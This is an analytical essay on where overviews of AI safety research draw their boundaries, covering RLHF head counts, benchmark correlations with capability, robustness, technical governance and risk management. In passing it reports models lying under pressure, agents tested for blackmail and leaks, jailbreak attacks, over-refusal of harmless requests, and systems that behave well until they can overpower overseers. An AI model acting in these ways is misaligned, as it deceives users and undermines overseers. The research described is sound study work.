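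Counting people is harder because the staff who do RLHF also do other work. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists 40 full-time equivalents working on safety at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and five at Meta. One reader was surprised that the Anthropic and DeepMind figures were so low. The author acknowledged that including staff who sometimes work on safety could add significantly to the total.

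Most of the more than 500 people Arb Research counts under iterative alignment are presumably in that position, since they belong to the companies' post-training teams. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference alignment (which includes RLHF) and reinforcement learning for capabilities. Someone who improves a model's mathematics by rewarding correct solutions might therefore be on the same team as someone who trains it not to deceive users.

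A rough calculation shows how much the choice matters. It assumes that the field has 600 people without the post-training teams, 90 of them at the four companies above, and that the post-training teams have another 500 people, all at those companies. The one-fifth in the middle row is invented.

| Share of post-training staff time counted as safety | Size of the field | Share of the field at the four companies |
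|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 15% |
| One-fifth | 700 | 27% |
| All | 1,100 | 54% |

In the first row, most AI safety work happens at institutes, universities and small organisations, with a minority at the big developers. In the last row, most of it happens at those developers. A funder relying on the first row might hire more people to work with the developers, while one relying on the last might support independent researchers instead.

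A change in who is counted could also look like growth. The same analysis estimates that the number of technical staff has grown by 21% a year. If its next edition included all 500 post-training staff, that change alone would add as many people as three years of growth at that rate.

A map of the field that sized topics by papers instead of people would show iterative alignment and unlearning as equally large. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 18 outputs across its two entries on iterative alignment, which cover work during and after initial training. It also lists 18 for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model, and estimates that 10 to 50 full-time equivalents work on it. Iterative alignment therefore has at least ten times as many people per listed output. This ratio is a poor measure of productivity, because post-training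 staff spend much of their time on products and publish only some of what they learn, and the review lists some related work under other headings.

### Judging RLHF by its authors' motives

Overviews can decide which RLHF work to include by asking why people did it. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) sorts the work by purpose into "general alignment" and "safety alignment", and includes both. Its examples of safety alignment include training one model to score how well an answer performs and another to score its harmfulness. The separate harmfulness score shows that the work was meant to improve safety. In ordinary RLHF, a single score may reflect both performance and harmfulness, and a reader can't tell which the developers cared about more.

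Even people who know the developers may disagree about their motives. Christiano believed that ChatGPT came from a team led by John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. Habryka thought Schulman was motivated by safety and would have dropped the work if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to commercial AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Both were well informed and still disagreed about one person, so someone who spends two hours on an entry is unlikely to do better at judging the motives of hundreds of strangers.

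### Asking whether companies would do it anyway

A second test excludes work that companies would do even if they didn't care about safety. Nielsen calls technical alignment work largely "market-supplied safety". He argues that AI companies spend more on it as they grow, until it dominates the field and people mistake its size for importance. He would rather see people strengthen governance and defences outside the companies.

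This is a sensible consideration for a funder, but the answer for RLHF depends on the date. In 2017 few researchers were interested in it. Habryka notes that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the only capabilities-focused lab to set up its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. By 2023 the commercial case was obvious. Critch's neglect scores for research on learning people's preferences follow the same trend. A strict version of the test would count Christiano's early papers as safety research but exclude later papers on the same method.

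Like any boundary based on neglect, the market test also excludes work once it succeeds. Adam Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, argues that safety researchers should create techniques so effective that they become competitive advantages. He says that several countries now have leading AI developers, and that we are only as safe as the least safe model. The market test would exclude such techniques.

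Christiano's position also has some tension in it. If companies would soon have developed RLHF anyway, his work did little to speed up AI, but it also did little to make AI safer. He answers that developing it early let people start on the next problem sooner. That is reasonable, though the follow-up methods started slowly, so the benefit was smaller than he had hoped.

### Asking whether the failure would persist

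The third test is closest to Christiano's own. It includes a project if the failure it addresses is likely to remain, or get worse, as models become more capable. His examples of promising work include:

- preventing failures that are very rare but very costly;
- training models to answer correctly when people can't easily check the answer;
- fixing cases where a model seems to know the truth but says something else;
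- creating small-scale examples of a system that behaves well until it can overpower its overseers.

This test has to apply to individual projects. A project that helps raters find hidden errors in long computer programs would pass, even if the researchers only wanted to sell a better coding assistant, because the programs will get longer and the errors harder to see. Making a chatbot's tone friendlier would fail, even if the researchers worried about extinction. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* reports that a researcher known as Davidad draws a similar distinction between the narrow RLHF used in ChatGPT, which he considers insufficient for alignment, and a broader family of methods.

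Recent work gives reasons to doubt that ordinary RLHF would pass. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes that people can remove its safety training fairly easily, for instance by training the model further or deleting some of its artificial neurons. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues that RLHF merely adapts a model to a particular use and can't guarantee safety. A guarantee would require RLHF to remove every unsafe ability the model picked up in its initial training, and the reward model may also learn the wrong lessons from people's choices. This is a good argument against relying on RLHF alone, but hardly any safety measure comes with a guarantee, so it is a weak argument for excluding RLHF from safety research.

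The main difficulty is that nobody can observe how a method will work on models that don't exist yet. Arb Research's summary of the case for iterative alignment mostly lists assumptions about these models, for example that progress will be smooth and that deceiving people will be hard for a model without practice. People who accept these assumptions will expect RLHF to keep working, but those who don't may see it as cosmetic.

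Researchers can collect some evidence in the meantime. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes attempts to reduce ten known failures through "alignment post-training". The experiments measured whether the models kept their abilities in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how companies now build many of a model's abilities. Testing this would show whether a fix lasts through one more stage of training, but not whether it would hold in a much more capable model.

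For an overview of severe risks from future AI, this is still the best of the three tests, because it concerns what such an overview is meant to track, and readers can look at the work and dispute the answer. It would be too strict for an overview based on the Safety Conception, because training a present-day chatbot not to encourage suicide prevents harm even if the next model needs completely different training. In either kind of overview, the compilers could include a paper on RLHF without adding the whole team behind it to the head count. They would need to estimate how much of the team's time goes on work that passes their test, and publish that fraction so that readers can substitute their own.

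## Can measurement separate safety research from capability and robustness work?

The tests for RLHF research all depend on judgements about motives, markets or future models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the difference between safety and capability instead. They checked whether the models that score well on safety benchmarks are just the ones that score well on benchmarks in general. If so, a company can raise its safety score by training a bigger model, without doing any safety work.

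The team wants researchers to aim for differential safety progress, meaning technical improvements that raise a system's safety more than its other qualities. A clear case would be halving the number of dangerous requests a model obeys without changing its mathematical ability or general knowledge.

### How the method works

The calculation has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Put them in a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
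2. Rescale every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark dominates because its scores are more spread out.
3. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. If *B* is the rescaled matrix and *PC₁* the list of weights, model *i*'s capability score is the *i*th entry of *B* · *PC₁*.
4. Rank the models by capability score and by their score on a safety benchmark, with the safest model at the top, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

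The first principal component accounted for 70.8% of the variance in capability results among the chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models, which have only learned to continue text. One of the researchers, adamk, discussed this procedure in the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), a forum post he wrote with Ren and colleagues. He explained that it gives more weight to benchmarks that distinguish better between models, and he suspected that a plain average would give much the same results.

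A Spearman correlation uses only the order of the models. Suppose five models have capability ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and safety ranks 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4. The rank differences are −1, 1, 0, −1 and 1, and their squares add up to 4. With *n* models and no ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)). Here it gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings would give 1 and opposite rankings −1.

Ren and colleagues write these correlations as percentages, so 0.8 becomes 80%, and they call anything below 40% low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. Their capability benchmarks have an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

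### Results by area

About half of the safety benchmarks turned out to be highly correlated with capability. These are the main results for chat models, leaving robustness aside for now:

| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Supervising very capable AI | GPQA | 77.7% |
| | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 81.2% |
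| Ethics | ETHICS (recognising moral considerations) | 82.2% |
| | MACHIAVELLI (conduct in text adventure games) | −49.9% |
| | Sycophancy (not just agreeing with the user) | −66.8% |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| | BBQ, unambiguous questions | 76.8% |
| | Winogender | 75.6% |
| Calibration | Brier score | 95.5% |
| | Root mean square calibration error | 20.1% |
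| Knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP, three subjects | −81.1% to −87.5% |

In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and in MT-Bench, language models grade conversations. People tend to prefer clever answers, so it isn't surprising that capable models win. The most negative results are for weapons knowledge, because a model that knows more biology also knows more that could help somebody make a weapon, which lowers its safety score on WMDP.

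BBQ shows how safetywashing can happen. One of its ambiguous questions describes a man and a woman who go to the gym and asks which is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to know, and a model that picks the man may be relying on a stereotype. The unambiguous questions supply the missing information, so they mostly test reading comprehension. BBQ includes them for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on them as a safety measure for its Gemma models.

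Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Its two measures, calibration error and the Brier score, differ because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both have a calibration error of zero. The Brier score adds a second term, which is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second, so the more accurate model gets the better (lower) score. The calibration figures in the table are correlations with accuracy on MMLU. For calibration error, the correlation is 20.1% on MMLU but 47.9% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and the PIQA figure is above the team's threshold for a low correlation.

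Twenty-six models is a small sample for drawing such distinctions. By a rough calculation, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true one anywhere from about zero to nearly 70%. Even that range assumes the models are independent, but eight of them are different sizes of Qwen-1.5. The results also depend on training. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, the correlation was 30.8% for base models and −37.3% for chat models, while on CrowS-Pairs it was −31.6% for base models and 28.5% for chat models.

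### Newer models

The study covered only openly available models from 2024 or earlier, but its first step still seems sound. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed ten widely used capability benchmarks across 156 models and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough follow-up on safety benchmarks, supports part of the original finding. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to other tests in their own category, though the relationship was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only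 bias result that companies publish with a new model, was more closely related to reasoning tests than to other bias tests.

Resistance to harmful requests behaves differently. Desai and colleagues found that models which refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found the same trade-off across eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models. They needed three factors to describe the results: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context. A single factor explained only 47% of the variance, compared with 77% for all three, so it makes little sense to ask whether "safety" as a whole can be separated from capability. A low correlation with capability also doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A developer could raise a model's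 score on a refusal benchmark by making it refuse nearly everything.

Studies of AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks in several steps, mostly find weak or unstable links between general capability and safety. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues combined scores on MMLU and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and compared them with other test results for up to 22 models. The combined score had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they added newer models, bringing the total to about 40, the last two correlations became 0.34 and −0.16, although these changes could be due to chance.

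The same project shows that correlations based on only a few models can be misleading. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between two agent-safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents choose unsafe actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measures capability by ratings from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Ren and colleagues had treated the same ratings as a measure of alignment, which shows how much these results depend on whether researchers label a benchmark as capability or alignment. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites several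 benchmarks with early evidence that more capable agents are more vulnerable to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own.

Scoring methods may also explain some of the pattern. Desai and colleagues found in one comparison that two benchmarks were more likely to agree if they shared an answer format than if they were meant to measure the same thing. Most capability benchmarks have answers that software can check, whereas jailbreak tests usually need another model to judge free text. This difference could make jailbreak resistance look more separate from capability than it is. It can't be the whole explanation, because a language model also grades MT-Bench, which has one of the higher correlations.

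### Robustness falls on both sides

Whether to count robustness has a large effect on the apparent size of the field. ETO includes it, and noise and outliers are the largest group of risks in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review. Ren and colleagues' results for robustness range from almost perfect correlation to moderately negative:

| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
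| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that are hard to classify | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Questions people wrote to fool earlier language models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger attacks of a similar kind | 45.8% |
| GCG | A calculated string of text added to a harmful request | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Prompts that people wrote to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
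| PGD | Small, calculated changes to an image | −41.8% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model wrote and refined | −42.8% |

People who want to exclude robustness from AI safety argue that it is part of being good at a task. Driverless cars would be more widespread if they could handle more unusual situations, so making them more robust makes them more capable. They add that a superintelligent system would be unlikely to misread an image because of a few altered pixels. People who want to include robustness reply that being able to survive poison doesn't make a person more intelligent, and that software can be secure against malformed inputs without being any faster. They also doubt that intelligence alone would prevent such errors, because intelligent people still fall for optical illusions and attackers improve along with defenders.

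Ren and colleagues list these arguments as examples of intuitions that cannot settle the matter. But the two sides seem to mean different kinds of robustness. The car argument concerns noise and unfamiliar conditions, and the poison argument concerns deliberate attack.

Tolerance of noise looks most like ordinary capability. The original GLUE tests have a 61.7% correlation with capability, and adding typos and distractions in AdvGLUE made almost no difference to it. *FLUKE* (2025) compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 on mathematics problems with altered wording. The score for lack of robustness fell from 10% in the smallest model to 2% in the largest when the problems contained spelling changes, but only from 22% to 18% when they contained negation. A larger model therefore helps with superficial noise but much less with changes that affect the meaning. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) argues on theoretical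 grounds that robustness is a matter of capacity. In its mathematical account of how models learn from examples in a prompt, the largest disturbance a model can tolerate grows with the square root of its capacity, so tolerating twice the disturbance would take four times the capacity.

Distribution shift, where a model is given data unlike its training data, is harder to classify. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that larger image classifiers handled shifted images better, but that their higher accuracy on normal images explained the improvement. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), a study of 326 image models, found that adversarial training made models better at handling images from other domains, such as sketches, but less accurate on normal images. Because accuracy on normal images fell, that improvement can't be just a gain in capability.

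To compare models fairly, Hesse and colleagues divided each model's accuracy on altered images by its accuracy on normal ones. A model that drops from 80% to 60% and one that drops from 90% to 67.5% both score 0.75, so the second model's higher overall accuracy doesn't raise its score. Early research on noisy images also used measures that adjusted for general ability, but according to Ren and colleagues, later researchers moved away from them.

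Resistance to attack is the property most plausibly separate from capability, though the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The PGD and ImageNet-A results come from different sets of models. Most of the models in the PGD set are copies of a few standard networks that researchers had trained against attacks of various strengths. Since such training makes a model harder to attack but less accurate, the negative correlation may mainly reflect how much of it each copy received. Hesse and colleagues also found that training on a larger dataset made transformers, a major type of image model, less resistant to attack, even though it improved their accuracy and tolerance of noise.

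The answer may be changing for language models. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) found that more capable models were harder to jailbreak, except for four early Llama models that resisted better than their capability would predict. More capable models were also better at attacking, so users' safety depends on whether target models improve faster than attacking models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), an analysis of a public competition to attack AI agents, reports little or no consistent relationship between capability and security.

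Extra thinking time might create a new link between capability and robustness. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), forty testers attacked OpenAI's o1-preview at five levels of computation, and the model was clearly most vulnerable at the lowest level. In the agent competition, however, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly more robust, and longer reasoning made almost no difference for o3-mini.

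An overview that treats robustness as one topic therefore has to either include a lot of ordinary accuracy research or leave out work on jailbreaks. Separate headings for noise, distribution shift and attack would be better. Compilers who want to cover all harms could still include all three. Yu and colleagues, for example, recommend treating distribution shift as a safety problem because of what can happen when a system fails in unfamiliar conditions.

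### Separability as a definition of safety research

Ren and colleagues go further and define AI safety as a set of research goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". Taken literally, this definition would reverse some common choices. It would include most bias research, which Arb Research and Delaney's team leave out. It would also exclude training on human preferences, which all five rules compared earlier accept, unless someone found a benchmark that separated it from capability.

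One problem is that a property can matter for safety even if it improves with capability. Suppose a hospital uses a model to check prescriptions, and more capable models miss fewer fatal drug combinations. A researcher who reduces those mistakes today may save lives, even if next year's models would have made fewer anyway. adamk and colleagues would leave such problems to capability researchers and have safety researchers work on those that will persist. This is reasonable advice about priorities, especially for anyone concerned with future systems, but it doesn't show that the prescription work falls outside safety research.

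A high correlation may also reveal more about the benchmark than about the research topic. Researchers use GPQA to study scalable oversight, which is about how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They might give non-experts GPQA questions and test whether a debate between two models helps them find the right answers. The 77.7% correlation shows that more capable models tend to answer more GPQA questions correctly, but not whether the debate helped the non-experts. Ren and colleagues conclude that many scalable oversight methods are repackaged capability research, but they would need to examine the methods to establish that.

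Better benchmarks can sometimes separate the two. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, measured honesty separately from accuracy by testing whether models lie under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Work on truthfulness could therefore fail the separability test with one benchmark and pass it with another.

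A comparison across models also can't show what a particular project contributes. A commenter on the forum post, shash42, pointed out that newer models may be both more capable and safer because their developers did more safety work on them. If companies started removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the correlation for weapons knowledge could turn positive. Someone could also lower a correlation on purpose by choosing which models to test. adamk agreed that the correlations are not causal and might not hold for future models, but defended them as a practical starting point for working out which problems will persist.

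*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) shows that a simple correlation between capability and safety can be misleading. It tested ten leading models in ten languages. Across the 100 model-language pairs, higher MMLU scores went with fewer successful attacks, with a correlation of −0.47. Removing each model's average and each language's average changed the correlation to −0.03, so a model that was unusually good at MMLU in a particular language was not unusually safe in it. Capability may still have a real effect, since removing the averages also removes the overall differences between models, but the original correlation can't establish one.

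Like the market test for RLHF, the definition would exclude work once the work succeeds. adamk and colleagues say the ideal would be to find training methods that make as many safety properties as possible improve with capability. If every company adopted such a method for jailbreak resistance, the correlation between jailbreak resistance and capability would rise, and jailbreak resistance would no longer count as a safety topic.

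A more direct test is to compare the same model before and after a change. Suppose one method raises a safety score from 60 to 75 and leaves the capability score at 70. Another raises safety by the same amount but also raises capability to 85, and training a larger model would have done the same. The first is differential safety progress and the second probably isn't, even though both used the same benchmark. Ren and colleagues doubt that a norm of holding the model constant would survive, because companies can ignore it when they advertise. This is less of a problem for people compiling an overview, who can check whether a paper reports both scores. They would still need another way to judge the many interpretability papers that don't change a model.

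## Is AI governance inside technical safety?

Some of the work that could prevent harm from AI doesn't change a model. Suppose a government wants to stop new models from helping terrorists make a virus. Policy researchers could draft a law requiring companies to test for this before release. Engineers could build a secure system that lets an outside examiner run the tests without being able to copy the model. A company's managers could decide in advance which test results would delay a release, and who would have the power to delay it.

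The law is policy, the secure system is technical AI governance, and the managers' plan is risk management. Overviews of technical safety usually leave out the law, but they differ on whether to include the other two.

### What technical AI governance covers

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) maps the technical work that supports AI governance. It defines "technical" work as work in the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related fields, and "governance" as the processes and structures through which people make, carry out and enforce decisions about AI.

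Such work can show where governments need to act, for example by tracking progress in video generation to predict the risk from deepfakes. It can help them choose between policies by giving them better information about how harms arise. It can also make rules enforceable, for example through audits that work without access to a model's internals.

Reuel and colleagues sort the open problems by what people need to be able to do:

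| Capacity | What it means | Example of an open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating AI systems and their effects on society | Tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data |
| Access | Studying systems and their data without unacceptable costs to privacy | Analysing chat logs without identifying the users |
| Verification | Checking claims about a system | Confirming which country a chip is in |
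| Security | Protecting systems from theft, tampering and misuse | Making a model hard to modify for harmful purposes |
| Operationalisation | Turning principles and laws into technical requirements | Writing a legal goal as a standard that engineers can apply |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI is developing and what it affects | Mapping the supply chain |

The first four capacities apply separately to each of four targets: data, computing power, models and algorithms, and deployment. The other two apply to all the targets at once.

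The paper separates this field from AI safety because it is "not aimed at directly improving the safety of AI systems". Yet its list includes better tests of models, unlearning and the detection of hostile inputs, which are also standard safety topics. The paper acknowledges some overlap, and explains in a footnote that it considers such measures only where they support governance. An unlearning method could therefore count as governance if it lets a company obey an order to remove somebody's data, and as safety if it removes knowledge of dangerous viruses.

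### Checking the size of a training run

Suppose the law limits a training run to 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and an inspector wants to use the chip-based check from the earlier list of invented works. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required American companies to report training runs above that size.

A company has 20,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, or 8 × 10¹⁸ for all of them. The company says that it trained a model for 100 days and then spent 50 days on climate simulations. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the training would have taken about 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is within the limit. If the company trained the model for all 150 days, it used about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations and broke the law. An inspector who only counts chips and days can't tell which happened.

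Reuel and colleagues describe two ways to find out. One relies on trusted hardware, a protected part of a chip that can vouch for what the chip is running. In this example it could work as follows:

1. The chips run the training program inside the protected area.
2. They produce a signed record of the program, with a hash of the data that went in and came out. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. Anyone who has the data can recalculate it, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct the data from the hash.
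3. The company keeps its data and model secret, and proves that the record refers to them by generating the same hashes.
4. The inspector adds up the operations that went into the model.

The other method uses a training transcript, in which the company saves hashes of the model at intervals during training, along with information about how the training went. The inspector then checks, on a computer cluster that both sides trust, that this training would have produced the finished model. If the transcript covers only 100 of the 150 days, the training it records should produce a different model from the one the company is selling.

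Neither method was ready in 2024. Trusted hardware needed new and unusually secure software on the chips, and the checks might have slowed large clusters too much. Transcripts were hard to check because randomness can make two honest runs of the same training program give slightly different results. Neither method solves the problem of chips that the inspector doesn't know about. Casper and Mindermann still list making these hardware tools efficient and integrating them into data centres as future work.

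The tools could also do harm, for example, if a government used them to watch people who have legitimate uses for powerful chips. Reuel and colleagues suggest designing the tools so that chip owners volunteer proof of what they have done and regulators cannot monitor or control the chips remotely.

### What the Singapore Consensus includes

Arb Research would leave all of this out as "technical policy". Casper and Mindermann also exclude policy research, but they include far more of the work that governments would rely on. The 2025 edition of their document had three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they exist. The 2026 edition adds a fourth, societal resilience, which means preparing society for misuse and failures that prevention doesn't stop.

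Risk assessment in this sense includes studying what happens after an AI system is released. Casper and Mindermann cite a study of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where discussion of emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on it. They also count uplift studies as risk assessment. These studies test how much better people do at a task, such as planning a biological attack, with help from an AI system.

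Some of the work on resilience has little to do with AI systems themselves. One priority is to screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that someone who gets dangerous instructions from a chatbot still can't buy the materials. Another is to fix software flaws faster once AI has found them. Reuel and colleagues, by contrast, leave out the use of AI to defend against harms from AI, even though their subject is governance.

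Casper and Mindermann also cover safety at the organisational level. When tests reveal a problem, the danger depends partly on whether the company escalates it or plays it down, and they note that audits of how companies handle such problems are still uncommon. They seem to exclude arguments about what governments should do but include most of the evidence a government would need to decide. Their guide for policymakers sorts the research priorities by policy area.

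### The same papers under another name

"Governance" can also mean the whole field. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies and six American universities. They kept about half, those that matched keywords such as "alignment", "robustness" and "governance", and then used a language model to remove most of those. They call the remaining 1,178 papers on safety and reliability "AI governance research".

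A language model then sorted these papers into eight categories, one of which was "Policy and Governance". A paper on the inner workings of a model therefore counts as AI governance research but falls outside the "Policy and Governance" category. Some of the papers also appear in Delaney's team's survey of technical safety research, because Strauss and colleagues took part of their data on Anthropic and OpenAI from that survey.

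They chose a wide definition of governance because they are interested in what AI does after release, which Delaney's survey didn't cover. They want companies to give outside researchers access to records of how people use AI products and what goes wrong. That purpose is reasonable, but the wide definition makes the governance label nearly useless for comparing studies. Everything in this collection counts as governance, whereas Silva and Oduro put only 28 of their 2,182 safety papers under technical governance and policy.

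The label can also mislead readers about the main result. Strauss and colleagues report that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers deal with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These are shares of all generative AI papers, and many of the papers that matched the keywords for these areas aren't about safety. For example, only 18% of the finance papers are.

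A rough calculation from their figures suggests that about 16% of the safety papers touch on one of these areas, assuming few papers fall into more than one. That is still a small share, but a reader who mistook the 4% and 6% for shares of "AI governance research" would think the gap is much worse than it is.

The next table applies the stated scopes to six kinds of work. It ignores rules about dates, institutions and where the work appeared.

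| Kind of work | Reuel and colleagues | Casper and Mindermann | Arb Research | Strauss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of a proposed AI law | Out | Out | Out | In |
| Chip-based check on training | In | In | Out | Unclear |
| Test for knowledge useful in making weapons | In | In | In, despite its stated rule | In |
| Unlearning of dangerous knowledge | In, if it supports governance | In | In | In |
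| Audit of a company's safety procedures | Out | In | Out | In |
| Study of how a current chatbot affects its users | In | In | Out | In |

### Risk management as a borderline case

Reuel and colleagues leave out organisational processes because they consider the challenges there mostly non-technical. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about those processes. It follows the stages in established risk management standards: planning, identifying risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable, and reducing them. But much of its chapter on reducing risk would fit in a survey of technical safety, since it covers filtering training data, unlearning, robustness and monitoring.

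The paper lists 39 open problems and classifies each by type. Nineteen arise because advanced AI fits badly with established risk management. Twelve concern practices that people broadly agree on but don't implement well. Only eight come from a lack of scientific or technical consensus.

These labels probably understate how much of the work is technical. One of the 19 problems of fit is how to make data filtering a dependable safeguard. Some evidence suggests that filtering can prevent a model from learning complex subjects in science and engineering but can't remove simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Finding out why would require experiments on models, which is technical work.

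Other problems, such as deciding how much risk of disaster people should accept, are hardly technical. American aviation rules set a limit of one failure per billion flight hours for failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability at which they must add safeguards. Whether a model has reached a threshold is a technical question.

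Ziosi and colleagues also worry about companies that judge a new model only by how much risk it adds to what already exists. If a company accepts 10% more risk with each release, the risk nearly doubles after seven releases, even though each increase looks small. Better tests would measure each increase more accurately but wouldn't determine when the company should stop.

It therefore makes more sense to classify each risk management problem by what would solve it than to accept or reject risk management as a whole. Making unlearning last would take a better algorithm. Giving examiners deep access to a model without exposing confidential details would take a secure computer system and some agreement about what they may see. Keeping auditors independent of the companies that pay them would take new funding rules, which are outside the scope of a technical overview even though the auditors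 use technical tests.

### Should technical overviews include it?

One reason to leave governance out is that it needs different expertise. Reuel and colleagues' guide for readers directs cryptographers, hardware engineers and cybersecurity specialists to different groups of problems. A reviewer who can judge an interpretability experiment may be unable to tell whether a chip is really tamper-proof. This matters if the overview grades the work, but less for a list like Arb Research's, whose compilers already cover many subjects in which they aren't specialists. However, the same guide recommends many of the problems, including the verification of training data, to machine learning researchers.

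Length is a better reason for leaving out technical governance. Arb Research's review is already very long, and it could refer readers to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* in one line. That would be enough for a reading list but not for an estimate of staff or funding, because an engineer who designs chips for verification could then be missing from the technical total without obviously belonging in the policy total.

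Reuel and colleagues separate governance from technical safety on the grounds that governance tools don't improve safety directly. This distinction is hard to apply consistently. A test for dangerous abilities doesn't make a model safer until somebody acts on the result, and most interpretability research also produces information that somebody else has to use. Overviews include both, so strictly requiring a direct effect on safety would exclude much of what they already list.

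If a company removes virology papers from its training data, the model may be less dangerous even if no outsider can confirm the removal. The opposing argument, that some safeguards achieve nothing unless others can verify them, is therefore too strong for data filtering. Verification matters when someone else has to rely on the company's word. Showing a regulator a clean dataset proves little, because the company may have trained the model on a different one. Reuel and colleagues describe a proposed method for proving which dataset a developer used, but it can miss small amounts of harmful data and requires the developer to hand over confidential data, code and model weights.

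The argument works much better for agreements. If two rival companies, or two countries, promise to keep their training runs below a limit, each has a reason to cheat and to suspect the other of cheating. The promise may be worthless without a reliable way to check that both sides are keeping it, so research on how to check counts as research on the safeguard itself.

Casper and Mindermann consider the science of preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse images comparatively mature, and say that the main obstacles are limited standardisation, limited adoption and safeguards that are easy to remove. An overview that listed only new detection methods could leave readers thinking that better detectors were the main need. Its compilers could correct this by recording whether companies use each method, without also reviewing policy research.

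The case for including technical AI governance is stronger than the case for leaving it out, at least in an overview that claims to cover all of technical safety. It should have its own heading so that readers who only want research on models can skip it. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safety Conception, a chip-based check is safety research because it aims to reduce harm from AI, and it is plainly technical. A paper on making AI companies liable for damage may have the same aim and so also count as safety research, in which case it would be left out only because it isn't technical.

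## What is lost when an overview counts mainly peer-reviewed papers?

Overviews differ in where they look for work as well as in which topics they include. Academic reviews often rely on peer-reviewed papers, which other researchers have critiqued before a journal or conference agreed to publish them. This gives readers some assurance of quality, but it leaves out the online forums where people first worked out many ideas about very capable AI.

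### The search behind *AI Safety for Everyone*

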